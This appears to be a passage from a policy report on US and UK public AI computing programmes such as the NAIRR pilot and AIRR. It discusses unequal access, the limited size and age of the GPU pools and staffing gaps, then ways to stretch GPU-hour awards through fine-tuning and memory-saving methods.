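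A second objection is that the computing time goes to universities that already have the most resources. R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, used about three-quarters of the time on the shared national systems from 2014 to 2023, but Allen and Taufer report that they also supplied about 71 percent of the users. The average R1 user got about a fifth more time than a user elsewhere. The concentration therefore comes mostly from who becomes a user. Larger awards for small colleges would change little if few of their staff apply.

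Staff there may have less time to apply and less evidence to support an application. Reviewers for the NAIRR pilot look for experience at a similar scale, and the British open access call scored applicants on their previous use of GPUs. Both rules put researchers who have never had GPUs at a disadvantage. The pilot's start-up projects and the UK's Gateway route, which favours first-time users when places are short, are meant to fix this.

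The NAIRR pilot has reached all 50 states, but it is small. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and NSF counts over 800 research projects. The federally supported machines that Dahan lists have about 3,500 Nvidia GPUs in total. If only the 900 teams and educators used them, each would get fewer than four, and they share many of the GPUs with ACCESS users.

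Age is a further problem. In January 2026, about 1,360 of those GPUs were H100s or GH200s, and about 830, nearly a quarter, were models that Nvidia launched before 2020. British machines age quickly too. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Cambridge's Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. In October 2026, the UK replaced Dawn with a new machine, Zenith, in AIRR's Gateway route. In the US, Horizon's 4,000 GPUs will more than double the pool on Dahan's list.

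AIRR awards provide computing time but no money, so a professor who wins a million GPU-hours still has to find an engineer who can keep a training run going on hundreds of GPUs. Klyman and colleagues report that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, and that research scientists at companies such as Meta earned about three times as much as computer science professors. NSF has begun to pay for support. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center and its partner in Texas for a NAIRR operations centre, which will run a single portal, train users and coordinate the providers. The award does not pay for GPUs.

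Public programmes also depend on decisions that researchers don't control. Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF announced the competition for that award in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. Three of the pilot's cloud partners, Nvidia, Amazon and Google, had paused their offers by January 2026. In the UK, the government can suspend any project's access in favour of urgent national work, and its 2026 open access call gave priority to fields such as fusion, materials and medicine. Under that call, a researcher looking for flaws in language models would have had to present the work as AI for scientific discovery.

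The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI, warns that large companies may capture much of the value of public computing. It recommends protecting public strategies from industry lobbying and considering conditions on who may use the machines. NAIRR's requirement to publish results is one such condition. The NAIRR pilot could also weaken outside scrutiny, as OpenAI's free programme for scientists could, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that supply services to it.

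### Making an allocation go further

An award in GPU-hours limits a project's total GPU time, not the memory of each GPU. A memory-saving method therefore makes the award last longer only if it reduces the GPU-hours the project uses or lets the project run on GPUs that others don't want.

Researchers can save the most GPU-hours by fine-tuning an existing model instead of pre-training a new one. At the speed MegaTrain reached on a GH200, a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover over a thousand fine-tuning runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, each with 100 million tokens. Pre-training the same model on 280 billion tokens would take about 25,000 hours, two and a half times the award. Where LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning, the award would cover even more runs.

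Memory savings also make old GPUs useful. Many of the oldest GPUs on Dahan's list have 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, too little to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way. With QLoRA, the model itself takes 6 gigabytes. A team that can work on these GPUs doesn't have to compete for H100s.

Other methods can waste part of an allocation, because slower training uses up more of the grant on a public machine, whereas on a lab's own machine it only takes longer. Going by the MegaTrain tests on a GH200, a team that streamed a very small model from ordinary memory without needing to would use 23 percent more GPU-hours than one that kept it on the GPU.

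Good settings can more than halve the GPU-hours a training run uses, as they did for Pythia-1B on four A100s. A NAIRR start-up project would easily cover the few hours of testing needed to find them. NAIRR reviewers also expect applicants to base their compute estimates on such tests, so a lab that can fit its model onto its own GPU can do some of this testing before it applies.
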